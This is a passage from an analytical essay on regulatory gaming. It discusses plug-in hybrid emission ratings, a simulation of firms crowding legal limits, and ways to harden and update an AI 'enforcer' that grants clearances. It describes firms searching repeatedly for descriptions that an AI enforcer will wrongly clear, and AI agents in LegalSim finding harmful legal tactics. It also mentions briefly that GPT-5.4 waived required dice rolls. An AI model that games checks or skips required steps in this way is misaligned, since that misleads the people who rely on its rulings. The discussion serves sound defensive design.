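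Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that owners can charge, are much further from their official figures. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that those registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on the road, against an official 24. The environmental group used data from 220,000 cars. Ordinary combustion cars emitted 169 grams, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

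Most of this gap comes from the *utility factor*, the share of driving that the test assumes is electric. A longer electric range raises the factor and so lowers the official emissions, even if the owner never plugs the car in. A manufacturer can fit a bigger battery, describe it truthfully, and get a better rating without much benefit to the climate. This resembles the uneaten carrots in Bambauer and Zarsky's example. It involves no deception in the test, unlike the defeat devices, and officials can correct it only by changing how they calculate the rating.

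The EU tightened the utility factor in 2025 and planned to tighten it again on November 29, 2026. In March, European carmakers and suppliers asked the Commission in a letter to freeze it (*Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, 2026). The day before the change was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*, 2026). According to Fakti's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*, the Commission acknowledges in the draft a "significant difference" between road and test emissions, but says manufacturers need temporary flexibility to improve the cars. Parliament and the member states can still object.

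The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* points out that a car that emits 145 grams can count as 24 towards its manufacturer's legal target. The Commission has millions of measurements showing that the ratings are wrong, but it can be slow to correct them when the parties that benefit object. A river authority with good data on dead trout could face the same pressure from the firms it had cleared.

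European law provides for reopening some approvals. According to the European Commission's *Cars and vans*, if checks on cars in use find deviations or "artificial strategies", authorities must ensure that the certificates are corrected, and the Commission takes the findings into account when it calculates the manufacturer's emissions. That power is better suited to dealing with a defeat device than a mistaken utility factor, because the utility factor applies to every manufacturer.

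### A simulation of firms near the limit

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses a simulation to compare several defences. Eighty firms learn by trial and error how close to go to a legal limit on risky conduct. They choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it, and sometimes copy profitable competitors. The paper measures the share of firms that stay just within the limit.

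| Rule and enforcement | Firms just inside the limit | Average harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague rule, never updated | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rule, never updated | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable rule, updated in response to harm or clustering near the limit | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| The same, plus randomized audits and a check on harm | 0.380 | 0.177 |

The machine-readable rule moved firms closer to the limit and increased harm. Updating it reduced harm a little but had no clear effect on how many firms stayed near the limit. The final design removed nearly all of the extra harm without increasing the expected number of audits.

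Most of that improvement came from the check on harm, which triggers an intervention when a noisy and partly delayed measure of harm gets too high. In a smaller set of He's runs, removing this check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomization raised it only to 0.179. Auditing more often without either feature left harm at 0.196.

The costs, profits and harms of the seven strategies in He's model are invented, so the difference between 0.367 and 0.411 doesn't estimate the effect of machine-readable law. The model also assumes that machine-readable rules help firms adjust faster and copy each other more, which builds in part of the result. When He made only the enforcement signal more precise, the share of firms near the limit was 0.376. The firms in the model also change their conduct rather than the wording of a description, and a firm just inside the limit is obeying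 the law.

Checking for harm would plausibly keep its advantage outside the simulation, because a fish count doesn't depend on how anyone described the discharge. It would work less well if the harm took ten years to appear, or if twenty firms used the same river and nobody could tell which firm's copper had killed the trout. He recommends that the check usually trigger a review instead of automatic liability, and that firms receive reasons and be able to contest the result.

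Simulation can also help an authority find weaknesses before it finalizes the enforcer. In *LegalSim*, Badhe (2025) had AI agents play opposing sides in simulated lawsuits, and they found legal but harmful tactics, such as repeated document requests that ran up the other side's costs. Badhe hasn't tested these findings against real cases, but recommends this kind of search to test legal procedures before anyone uses them. An authority could run guided searches on its own enforcer and correct the false clearances it found before launch.

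### Updating the enforcer

After launch, correcting a mistake means changing the enforcer, which makes some previously winning descriptions fail. If the old version predicts the new one as well as the proxy predicted the enforcer in the earlier example, a description that won before has a 40% chance of winning now. But a firm with a copy of the new version can find another winning description in 50 more tries on average, for about a dollar.

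An update therefore protects the river best if it comes after the firm's last chance to test. The authority could, for instance, accept filings until the end of March and then rule on them with a version of the AI that nobody outside the authority had seen. It could publish that version afterwards so outsiders could look for mistakes. Honest firms would lose some certainty, because they couldn't test their descriptions on the version used for the ruling.

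Vehicle testing suggests that the benefit of an update can fade. In earlier analyses of drivers' fuel logs, the gap between on-road and laboratory carbon dioxide emissions was about 8% for 2018 cars approved under the new laboratory test, down from 37% in 2016. In the latest analysis, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 11–12% for cars from 2021 to 2023, and it is still widening. A new version can also be worse from the start. For example, GPT-5.4 waived more of the required dice rolls than GPT-5 did.

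The authority must also decide what happens to clearances that the old version granted. Cancelling a clearance because the software changed would be harsh on a firm that had built a plant relying on it. The IRS's approach would usually protect a firm that had relied on its ruling in good faith, but would also leave some false clearances in force.

As a compromise, officials could run the old filings through the new version and read only those it refuses. In the earlier example with 200 tries per party, the enforcer cleared 900 lawful plans and 98 forbidden ones. With a 40% overlap in winning descriptions, the new version would refuse about 59 of the forbidden plans. If it also wrongly refused 10% of the lawful ones, officials would read 149 filings instead of 998, and about two in five would be forbidden. No firm would lose its clearance until a person had found its plan broke the rule.

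Updating the enforcer is the option that conflicts most with the reason for wanting a fixed one. In Forethought's scheme, an authority stores the original AGI so that later leaders can't quietly change what the constitution means. Anyone who can patch the enforcer to close a loophole can also patch it to favour an ally. Two countries bound by a treaty would both have to inspect and approve every patch.

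The two countries could agree on a permanent set of test cases with the correct rulings, and accept a new version of the enforcer only if it got them all right. This would let them fix errors elsewhere while keeping the rule's agreed meaning in those cases. It wouldn't settle a dispute over whether a newly discovered clearance was an error. Somebody would still have to decide what the treaty meant, which the countries had built the enforcer to do.
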